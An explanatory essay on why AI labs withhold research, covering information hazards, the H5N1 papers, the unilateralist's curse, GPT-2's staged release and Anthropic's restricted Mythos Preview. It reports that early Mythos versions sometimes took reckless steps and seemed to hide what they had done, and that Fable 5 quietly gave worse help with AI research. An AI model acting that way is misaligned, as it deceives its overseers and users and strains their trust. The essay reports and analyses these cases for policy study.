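# Safety and Security Reasons for Withholding AI Research, and the Commercial Motives Behind Them

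## What AI labs publish and what they keep back

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models that are among the most capable, and they choose how much of their research to publish. They withhold some results, methods, datasets and whole models, either temporarily or permanently. They often say they do this for safety, because publication would help attackers, make their models easier to steal, or speed up a dangerous race. Withholding research also protects their lead over competitors and can help them in lawsuits.

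*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to a university. A university group cannot easily build a leading model to see how it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

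### What a lab could publish

An AI model is a large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, usually billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A hospital could run it on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. Speakers of a small language could train it further on their own texts, and independent researchers could test it for flaws. But further training can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer can neither monitor such use nor recall the weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the model still has it.

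The *architecture* is the design of the model, and the *training methods* are the recipe that produces its weights. Publishing them gives others the knowledge to build a model, but not a working system. Other scientists can check the results and improve on them, but so can a rival company, or a government that wants a powerful model without anyone else's safeguards. A full recipe that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to follow is of little use to a lone criminal, so fewer people could use it to do harm than could use published weights, and they would need to be much richer.

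*Training data* is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. A lab can release the data or only describe where it came from. Either would help auditors, because the data shapes what the model can do. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Either would also help authors find out whether a company used their books. Releasing the data would save competitors a great deal of work, and any hazardous material in it would reach everyone who downloaded it.

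Labs also test what their models can do and what risks they pose, and often publish the results in a report called a *system card*. Customers and regulators rely on these results. A score alone gives an attacker almost no help, but a detailed account of which requests got past the safeguards could serve as instructions until the lab fixes the weakness.

Some research does not belong to any one product. *Capability research* makes AI systems able to do more, while *safety research* is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. The main argument for publishing a safety technique is that other labs can adopt it, although people who want to defeat it can study it too. The line between the two kinds of research is not always clear. Choosing training data carefully can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, which is safety research, but it can also make a model much better for its size. Stanford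 HAI describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B used careful data selection to match a far larger model on several benchmarks.

Finally, a lab can use its models to make discoveries outside AI research, such as a mathematical proof, a candidate drug or a flaw in widely used software. Any danger then comes from the discovery itself. For example, the software's maintainers need to know about the flaw to fix it, but an attacker could use the same description to break in.

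### Five ways of holding back

Labs usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides these options by what is released, when, and to whom.

Delaying a publication changes only when it appears. Google DeepMind reportedly places an embargo on some of its papers. Documents that accompany a product can also come out late. Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford University (2025), and British lawmakers raised the issue because the company had made public commitments about such releases.

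A lab can publish a report but omit the details that a reader would need to repeat the work, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training method. A lab can also restrict access, giving selected people what it withholds from the public. In November 2026, OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported.

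Non-publication means that no paper or report appears, although outsiders know there is something to report. Stanford University noted, for example, that Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. A company goes further when it conceals that a finding exists, and outsiders learn of such cases only after the secrecy ends. Bengio and colleagues can say in general terms that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, but it is harder for outsiders even to ask what those systems have found or what the companies have learned in building them.

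The forms of withholding differ in practice because people can object only to decisions they know about. For example, a researcher can apply for access to a restricted model, and a lawmaker can complain about a late document.

### Releasing a model without the research, and the reverse

A company can sell a model without revealing how the model was made. It usually does this through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a model on the company's computers. Stanford HAI found that this was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code.

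A lab can also publish research about a model without releasing the model. DeepMind described Flamingo, which handles images and text, in a 2022 paper, yet Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of a fully closed model, one that users cannot interact with at all. Other companies release the weights but withhold the research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases with downloadable weights. None came with the account of the training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

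So a reason for withholding has to fit the thing withheld. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, but that doesn't explain why a company won't name its main sources of training data. And a company that already sells its model to the public can't justify keeping the model's size secret by citing the danger of letting people use it.

### From open publication to selective disclosure

In the 2010s, AI research was an exception to the usual secrecy of technology companies. According to Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024), firms hired academics away from universities by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing, and their papers shared their findings with the universities. In one such paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture OpenAI then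 used to build its GPT models. Researchers also defended open publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new closed-access journal.

The openness of those years had limits. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few labs always published systems a reader could run, and that papers often lacked the models, data or code for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. That same year, OpenAI divided the field by withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

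A larger change followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which set off a race to commercialize the labs' research. By February 2024, Albergotti reported, top firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about how Gemini worked. Anthropic was still committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back capability findings, citing competitive reasons. Albergotti called Meta the lone outlier because it still published its research and released its Llama models. A year later, Meta released Llama 4 without an accompanying report.

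Counts of scientific papers loosely fit this account. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of AI papers that were industry-funded rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, also puts the peak of industry participation between 2018 and 2021. Industry's share can fall because universities publish more, so neither count measures secrecy directly.

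The conference study found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their code and data better than academic papers have. It suggests that companies may now publish when the material no longer gives them an edge, or when openness suits their strategy or reputation. If so, companies would appear increasingly open to anyone who judged them only by their papers, even as they kept more back.

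### How much the companies disclose now

The most detailed measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, with a point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

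The table gives some of the results from Wan and colleagues for the companies' flagship models.

| Item | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Weights, open for download | 5 |
| Detailed description of the architecture | 5 |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Computing power for the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
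| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of the safeguards | 3 |
| Security measures against theft of the weights | 8 |

Twelve companies published results on what their models could do, but only four published results on the harm their models might cause. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for this difference, which is that capability results advertise a product, while risk results could increase liability and invite lawsuits. The danger of publishing risk results is unlikely to be the only reason nine other companies did not publish them, because Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were among the most capable, were two of the four that did.

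The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but changes to the index make the trend less certain. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same in the 2025 edition. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which ranked in the bottom half. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. This drop is a decline in disclosure of a sort, but it also makes the scores harder to compare.

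Disclosure has fallen, though nobody can say by exactly how much. The better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, gave its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code. By 2025, 4 had open-source code and 80 had unreleased code.

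All these measures concern models companies have announced. None of the Index's 100 items covers discoveries made with a model, or experiments that never led to a product, so a company could score 100 while withholding an important finding. Companies also share some information with governments or industry partners but not with the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour such private disclosure.

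Bengio and colleagues argue that policymakers lack evidence because AI developers withhold information. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Governments may then have to act on thin evidence and risk choosing useless or harmful rules, or wait for better evidence while the public remains exposed.

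### One act, several possible reasons

Suppose a lab finds a training method that makes models much better at spotting flaws in software, and does not publish it. This keeps the method from attackers, which may protect the public, and from competitors, which certainly helps the lab. Both reasons may have influenced the decision, and the people who made it may disagree about which mattered more. Outsiders see only that no paper appeared. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, including security, intellectual property and competitive advantage, but add that this secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

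Comparing companies does not show whether they withhold information for safety or for profit, because a company that cared only about one or the other would still grow more secretive as its models improved. Wan and colleagues infer from the gap between IBM and the other companies that transparency depends largely on what a company chooses to do. IBM's record does show that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most, and those models are likely to be both more dangerous if misused and more valuable to a rival.

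Whittlestone and Ovadya argued in 2019 for established procedures so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. To judge a lab's motive, an outsider needs evidence beyond the withholding itself: the reason the lab gave, whether that reason fits what it kept back, and whether the lab behaves the same way when safety and profit conflict.

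## The misuse argument and the idea of an information hazard

Labs that withhold research for safety usually worry that someone will use it to do harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

The definition of an information hazard leaves out misinformation. A false report that a poison is safe can kill people, but others can correct it. An accurate recipe for the poison contains no error to correct, so people who want to prevent harm have to limit who learns it or prepare for its use.

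Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. The first atomic bomb, for example, showed other countries that such a weapon was possible. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and discussing the worst ones saves an attacker the search. Attempts to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

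In AI, a model's weights and code are data, while the insight behind a new training method is an idea. A lab that removes the code from a paper reduces the data hazard, but the paper still reveals the idea. If a lab announces that it has found something too dangerous to publish, attackers learn that it exists and is worth looking for.

Bostrom's full list of information hazards covers much more than misuse. It includes the risks that embarrassing facts will damage a firm's reputation and that a competitor will obtain its intellectual property. A lab could therefore accurately call almost any unwelcome disclosure an information hazard. The misuse argument concerns only information that someone could use to injure other people. If tests show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, publishing the results may embarrass the developer, but it also warns patients. Bostrom observes that policies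 restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

### The five claims behind the argument

A lab that withholds a result to prevent misuse relies on five claims:

1. The result would help attackers.
2. It would help attackers more than defenders.
3. Attackers would not soon get it some other way.
4. Withholding will keep it from them.
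5. Science and the public will lose less from withholding than they gain in safety.

The argument needs all five, although each can be true to a greater or lesser degree.

### What attackers can use

Publication helps attackers only if they can understand and use the research. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that the benefit depends on how much else an attacker would need, such as money, equipment or further knowledge.

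Some evidence suggests that advanced research is of little use to the people who most want to do harm. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) contrasts two religious cults. In 1984 the Rajneeshees used a simple method, contaminating salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, and made 751 people ill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in a more sophisticated attempt to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin.

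But a publication can also reduce the skill needed for an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a publication help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Even a paper without code can lead other researchers to build tools that make the method easier to use.

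### What defenders can fix

A publication that helps attackers can also help defenders, by warning them of a problem or showing them how to solve it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the balance between these two effects the offence-defence balance of knowledge, and they compare several fields to show how much it varies.

Publication often helps defenders when the weakness is in software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the software's maker first and the public later, is based on this reasoning.

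Physical weaknesses can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and this would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Some biological weaknesses have no remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. Nuclear research favours attackers even more, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

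They argue that AI often exploits social weaknesses because it imitates things people do. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up and one that no software update can change. Warning the public has drawbacks too, because people who learn to distrust what they hear may also distrust what is true.

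Defenders might use AI to detect AI-generated content. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for its output. When they used the detector to filter the articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of the new examples. Detection can also be impractical. To catch a faked voice, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones.

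Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and don't measure how often attackers or defenders used published work. Their comparison with computer security also limits the conclusion, because when an AI model discovers a software flaw, the software's maker can patch it like any other. A method for finding thousands of flaws is a harder case, because defenders have to fix them all and an attacker needs only one.

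### What attackers would learn anyway

The *marginal risk* of a publication is the harm it causes beyond what would have happened without it. If attackers already have the information, or will have it next week anyway, the marginal risk is small even when the information is very dangerous.

Attackers might discover a result themselves or learn it from each other, so publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A government's intelligence service may be above it and an ordinary fraudster below it. People who favor publication sometimes point out that hostile governments can do the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this applies only to the most capable attackers, and that many others have less talent and computing power. Defenders also differ in how much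 they need publication. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may learn of a threat without a published paper.

Another lab might publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ignore this possibility and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is good for writing a common rule, since rediscovery would take longer if every lab held back. It is less useful for predicting what one lab can achieve alone. If a rival intends to publish next month, a lab that withholds the result keeps it from the public for at most a month.

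### Whether secrecy lasts, and what it costs

Research is hard to contain. Holtcamp notes that once scientists have written a manuscript, it is virtually impossible to control its spread around the world. Employees of AI labs also change jobs and take what they know with them. But Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that even a delay can make a substantial difference if it gives defenders time to prepare. A delay helps only if somebody can build a defence and knows that one is needed.

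The costs of withholding are harder to see than a possible attack, because they fall on people who never learn what they missed. Other researchers cannot check or improve a withheld result. Whittlestone and Ovadya write that less openness could also give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such costs out of their framework, which covers only security. Showing that publication would help attackers more than defenders is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish.

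Journal editors have sometimes decided that openness is worth the risk. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* received a paper on how terrorists could poison the American milk supply. The US health department asked the journal not to publish it. According to Holtcamp, the editors published it anyway and argued that open inquiry ultimately makes the public safer.

One response is that few results are dangerous enough to consider withholding. Holtcamp reports that an initial screening of 3,444 progress summaries that researchers had sent to the US National Institutes of Health flagged 2.9% as potentially useful for harm. The share could be larger in AI, where many methods are general enough to help either a doctor or a criminal. Another response is to publish the main findings and give the sensitive details only to people who need them. American officials tried to arrange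 this for two papers on bird flu.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, and 340 of those people had died. Some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower, because people with mild infections were rarely tested.

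The H5N1 bird flu virus did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among humans. The work could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in birds and might contribute to vaccines, but it could also help someone start a pandemic. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

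The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board had no power to stop publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In 2005, it had quickly supported publication of research that recreated the 1918 flu virus (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014, *Restricted Science*). In December 2011, however, all 23 members recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments and share them only with scientists who needed them. The journals and researchers agreed, but *Science* wanted the government to provide a written plan for giving responsible scientists access.

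By then the idea had spread. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and that the press seized on the story. Removing the methods from the papers could reduce the data hazard, but it was already public knowledge that such a virus was possible. Two teams had also succeeded at about the same time, which suggested that other expert laboratories could do so, but was little evidence that terrorists could.

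In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. Epstein reports that it voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other. According to Holtcamp, the board reversed its position because it now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and because no agency was willing to run a system for sharing the details. Ken Berns, a board member, said officials had found "they couldn't make redaction work".

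The case shows how uncertain these judgements are, since the same experts changed their estimate of the danger within about three months. It is weaker evidence that restricted access cannot work, because nobody built the system that the board's first recommendation required. The case also differs from most decisions in AI labs, because Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish and the board that advised against it had no product to protect. When an AI lab decides to withhold its own research, the people who judge the danger may also profit from the secrecy.

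US policy has since moved towards stopping dangerous experiments before they produce results to publish. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that makes pathogens more dangerous in any of several ways, including by making them spread more easily. It does not generally prohibit purely computational research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The policy also tells research institutions not to release information that would compromise national security or laboratory safety, and includes confidential business information in the same sentence.

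### A worked example

An invented example shows how the five claims combine. Suppose publishing a result would add 0.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of an attack causing $1 billion in damage. The added risk lasts until others rediscover the result, after which the lab's decision no longer matters. The expected harm from publication is 0.002 × $1 billion, or $2 million a month. Suppose also that withholding the result would cost science and the public $10 million in lost benefits.

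| Time until others rediscover the result | Expected harm avoided by withholding | Benefit lost | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |
| 5 months | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 12 months | $24 million | $10 million | $14 million |

Withholding is the better choice if rediscovery takes twelve months and the worse one if it takes three. The break-even point is five months.

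Other assumptions would change the break-even point. It would rise to ten months if defenders could use the publication to halve the added risk, or if there were an even chance that the result would leak to attackers at once while honest researchers still went without it. The lost benefit might also grow with time. However long rediscovery took, withholding would be better if secrecy cost the public $1 million a month until then, and publishing would be better at $3 million a month.

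Suppose the lab would also earn $5 million by keeping the result from competitors, and adds this to the public benefits of withholding. Its break-even falls to two and a half months. If rediscovery is four months away, withholding prevents $8 million of expected harm but costs the public $10 million, so the public would be better off with publication. The lab would count $13 million in favour of secrecy and withhold the result. It could truthfully say that publication would help attackers, although it would have published without the $5 million.

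An outsider checking the decision would need an estimate of every number. The time to rediscovery may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what other labs know but have not published.

### The unilateralist's curse

If several labs have the same dangerous result, any one of them can make it public, and the others cannot undo the decision. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes a mistaken release more likely, even if every lab wants only what is best for the public.

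In their model, each lab estimates the value of publishing and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose publication would in fact do more harm than good, and each lab has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that one lab gets it right is 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* labs get it right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one publishes is

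1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten labs each independently have a 0.1 probability of wrongly releasing a dangerous result, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Whether the result comes out depends on the most optimistic lab, much as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win an auction and pay too much.

The 65% figure depends on the labs' errors being independent. If all ten labs relied on the same analysis, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10%. The problem also disappears if only one lab has the result.

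Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, although that may be impossible when the information itself is the danger. They could vote, or each could demand stronger evidence before acting, because if everyone else has held back, the one who wants to go ahead has probably made a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle, which is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, though most others with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, takes this history as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures.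 They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, so a tendency to act alone may have helped correct this. They accept that their principle would make things worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act.

AI labs may be too cautious about publishing a training method, because each can profit from keeping it secret. They are less likely to be too cautious about releasing a model that they hope to sell. A vote among the labs would not remove these biases, since all the labs may share them. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting others vote too, including the people the decision would affect.

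Before the current period of secrecy, many AI researchers were open to having risky work reviewed before release. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had presented papers at two leading conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), and 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. Still, 84% said that a general description of the methods must always be public, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. Researchers in companies and those in universities did not differ significantly on what to share.

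## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview are the best-known models that companies have held back for fear of misuse. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics suspected other motives in both cases. A company can sincerely overrate a danger or describe a real one for selfish reasons, so whether it believes its warning is a separate question from whether the warning is right.

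### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. It therefore released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of full size | Credibility score, out of 10 |
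|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI hoped to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Meanwhile, it gave the full model to four research groups. One of them, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. OpenAI said the results made it more inclined to release the full model, because its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than that of the version already public. The study measured whether people believed the text, not whether propaganda written by GPT-2 would change anyone's mind or vote.

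Other researchers found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Sophos (2019) reported that OpenAI had not seen any group do so and had found little evidence of misuse of any kind. OpenAI's detector recognized GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If the detector were equally accurate on human writing, it would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 articles written by people.

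OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a replica in *OpenGPT-2*. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI's own release in November added little to what an attacker could already download.

Some critics called the episode a publicity stunt. VentureBeat, which reported the charge, noted that OpenAI had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft and given up its purely nonprofit status. OpenAI's fear was probably sincere, even if it welcomed the attention its February announcement attracted. A stunt would not have required months of work with outside researchers, and OpenAI eventually released the full model for free, so it was not reserving a product for paying customers.

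The concern about misinformation from GPT-2 was also overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The staged release can't explain why the concern proved exaggerated, because anyone could use the full model from November onwards.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic had a more specific worry about Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding flaws in software and at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's ability to write exploits as one of the company's main reasons for the limited release.

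In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search cost less than $20,000. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If so, the model would also help attackers who could not write an exploit themselves.

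Some of Anthropic's results are less alarming in detail. In one test, the model exploited known flaws in the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with under 1% for its predecessor. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the test left out some of Firefox's defences, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. An outside tester found that the model could not find a new way to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

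Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

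The most useful independent review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about fifteen sets of tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the tests measured how well models write exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious flaws at more than three times the 2025 level, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

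Anthropic's warning was therefore accurate about exploits but may have overstated the advance in finding flaws. Epoch AI concludes that if the model had been widely available, defenders would probably have had to patch software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. The restricted release kept anyone from testing that forecast.

### Who got the model, and what the public got

Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)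 reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page system card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it did not put on sale. The card covers the model's misbehaviour as well as its abilities. For example, early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done.

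Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet, but it published hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later sees the document can use the code to check that it hasn't been changed. The hashes let Anthropic prove later what it had known in April without helping attackers.

The system card also withholds some details for a different reason, which is that Anthropic considers them "research-sensitive". Anthropic says that without them it can't fully support in public its claim that human researchers, not its earlier AI models, made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic told outside reviewers more. The danger of hacking is a much weaker reason to keep a training method secret than to keep an unpatched flaw secret.

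### Other explanations for the limited release

Anthropic's written safety policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the system card. The company may have been more cautious than its policy required. But because the decision was voluntary, outsiders have no rule to check it against, and several commercial explanations are also possible.

One explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Understanding AI cites what appears to be a leaked draft of the announcement, which described the model as very expensive to run, and notes that Anthropic was already limiting customers' use at busy times. A shortage would give a company reason to limit how much people use a model, but not what they use it for.

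Anthropic applied both kinds of limit when it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. It also diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, even for customers who paid by usage. So the shortage was real and may well have affected the timing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic blocked hacking in particular.

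Anthropic might also have restricted supply to keep the price high, but its later pricing makes this less likely. After their free credits, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Two months later, Anthropic charged only $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

The list of partners fits a plan to sell to large customers first better than the partners' terms do. Anthropic did not allow the use of Mythos Preview for ordinary programming, which large companies would have paid for, and the maintainers of free software are not large customers. Still, the programme introduced an expensive product to some of the world's biggest buyers of software, three of which (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Anthropic's models.

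Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive. If the warning had been empty, partners and government testers could have exposed it, and thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that it would quickly have backfired. Outside tests largely confirmed the warning, but a true warning can also be good advertising, so the tests are evidence of accuracy and only weak evidence about motive. Partners' praise also deserves some caution. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned in 2021 that testers might fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board choose the testers.

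The best-supported commercial motive is protecting a lead. Understanding AI points out that competitors can learn from any model they can use, and that they copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1 within months. A company with this motive would limit access while it was ahead, then release a version that was hard to use for building a rival. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had narrowed the gap, and Anthropic's Fable 5 came with a safeguard against distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. At first, Fable 5 also gave worse help with AI research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* reports that after an outcry, Anthropic kept this restriction but began notifying users. Anthropic defends the distillation safeguard on safety grounds, since a copied model might lack safeguards.

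### Fable 5 and the timing of its release

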